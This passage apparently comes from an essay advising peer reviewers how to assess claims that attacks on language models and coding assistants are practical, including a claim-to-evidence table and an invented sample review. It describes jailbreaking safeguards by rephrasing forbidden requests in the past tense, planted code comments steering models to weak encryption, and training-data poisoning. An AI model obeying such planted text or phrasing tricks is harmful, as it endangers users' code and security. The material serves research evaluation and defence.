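Schwinn and colleagues raise this problem themselves, calling it the "reality gap". Real attackers have to get past filters and monitoring as well as the model, so success on a simplified problem can create a false sense of security. In one of their examples, people working on the real problem found that they could get around the safeguards of most leading models by putting a forbidden request in the past tense. Automated attacks had missed this trick.

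They don't rebut the objection directly, but their closest answer is that simple tests should complement realistic ones, since not every paper has to deal with the whole problem. That is reasonable for the field as long as somebody also runs the realistic tests. It doesn't justify calling an attack practical in a paper that contains only the simple test.

Schwinn and colleagues' advice to reviewers needs a similar limit. They want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no open-source implementation or aren't part of an established set of tests, and to value comparable results above success against the newest commercial model. That makes sense for papers claiming that one method beats another, but applying it to every paper would discourage work on new weaknesses in real products, which established tests can't cover yet. They also propose that companies give researchers access to fixed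 versions of their models for a guaranteed period, which would make tests on commercial models easier to repeat. For coding assistants, vendors would also have to keep the surrounding software unchanged.

### A procedure for reviewers

A paper usually makes several claims, and the evidence may support only some of them. A good first step is to list the claims and match each to the access that the researchers tested.

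| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This text can steer this model | Tests on the model, with and without the text |
| This assistant is vulnerable | Tests in the product, with the text arriving by its normal route |
| An outsider could carry out the attack | Evidence that outsiders can write to that source |
| This method beats earlier ones | The same targets, access and number of attempts for every method |
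| This defence works | Attacks by someone who knows the defence and adapts to it |
| Developers are at risk | Evidence that the other prerequisites hold in ordinary use |

Authors may reply that their threat model follows earlier work. Reusing a threat model makes results easier to compare, but it isn't evidence that attackers have the access it assumes, because the first paper may have assumed too much and later ones copied it.

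A reviewer can then ask for a simpler baseline attack with the same access. For a method that searches for an effective comment, the baseline could be a fixed comment in plain English. If, hypothetically, the search succeeded in 73 per cent of trials and the plain comment in 65 per cent, the search would add 8 percentage points, and most of the danger would come from being able to insert a comment at all. In two of the settings that Hofer and colleagues tested, a baseline of random tokens worked better than tokens chosen with gradients.

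If a simple attack works nearly as well as an elaborate one, the elaborate method is less impressive, but the threat is more serious because more people could carry it out. Reviewers who care mainly about novelty may be tempted to reject a paper about the simple attack, which would encourage authors to add complexity that no attacker needs. Reviewers can avoid this by counting the discovery that a simple attack works as a contribution in itself.

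If the paper makes a claim about a coding assistant, ask for a test on a real product. It doesn't have to be large. One success in the researchers' own account proves that the attack is possible, and 20 trials give a rough idea of how often it works. If none of 20 independent trials succeeds, the true rate is probably below 14 per cent, because a higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time:

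1 − 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.95

The authors should record the product's version, its settings and the date, and repeat the experiment on an open model so that others can check it.

Reviewers can't reasonably ask for a full demonstration of every attack. Nobody should poison a commercial model to satisfy a reviewer, and Rando and colleagues note that training a large model even once can cost millions of dollars. For a poisoning attack, the reviewer can instead ask for separate evidence about each step, such as whether the text would pass published filters and whether its effect survives later training. The paper then has to present the full attack as an estimate.

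Reviewers can judge the claim that an attack is "practical" separately from the method. They can ask the authors to replace the word with a specific claim, such as "costs less than $10 once the attacker controls a plug-in". If the method is good but it's doubtful that an attacker would have the required access, reviewers usually ask for a narrower claim. Rejection makes more sense when practicality was the paper's main contribution and the evidence doesn't support it.

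The following review paragraph is invented, as are the paper and figures it describes:

> The search method is new, and the authors tested it carefully. With the planted comment, three open models chose weak encryption in 81 per cent of trials, compared with 6 per cent without it. This supports the claim that such comments can steer these models, but not the title's claim about coding assistants, because the authors pasted the comment directly above the line to complete. In a real attack, the assistant would have to find it inside an installed package. I would like to see a baseline with a fixed comment in plain English, and 20 trials in a current product with the comment in a package and a request that doesn't mention it. If the product never reads the package, I would still support publishing this as a study of models, but I would ask the authors to remove "practical" from the abstract.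 I rate the method as strong and the practicality as not shown.
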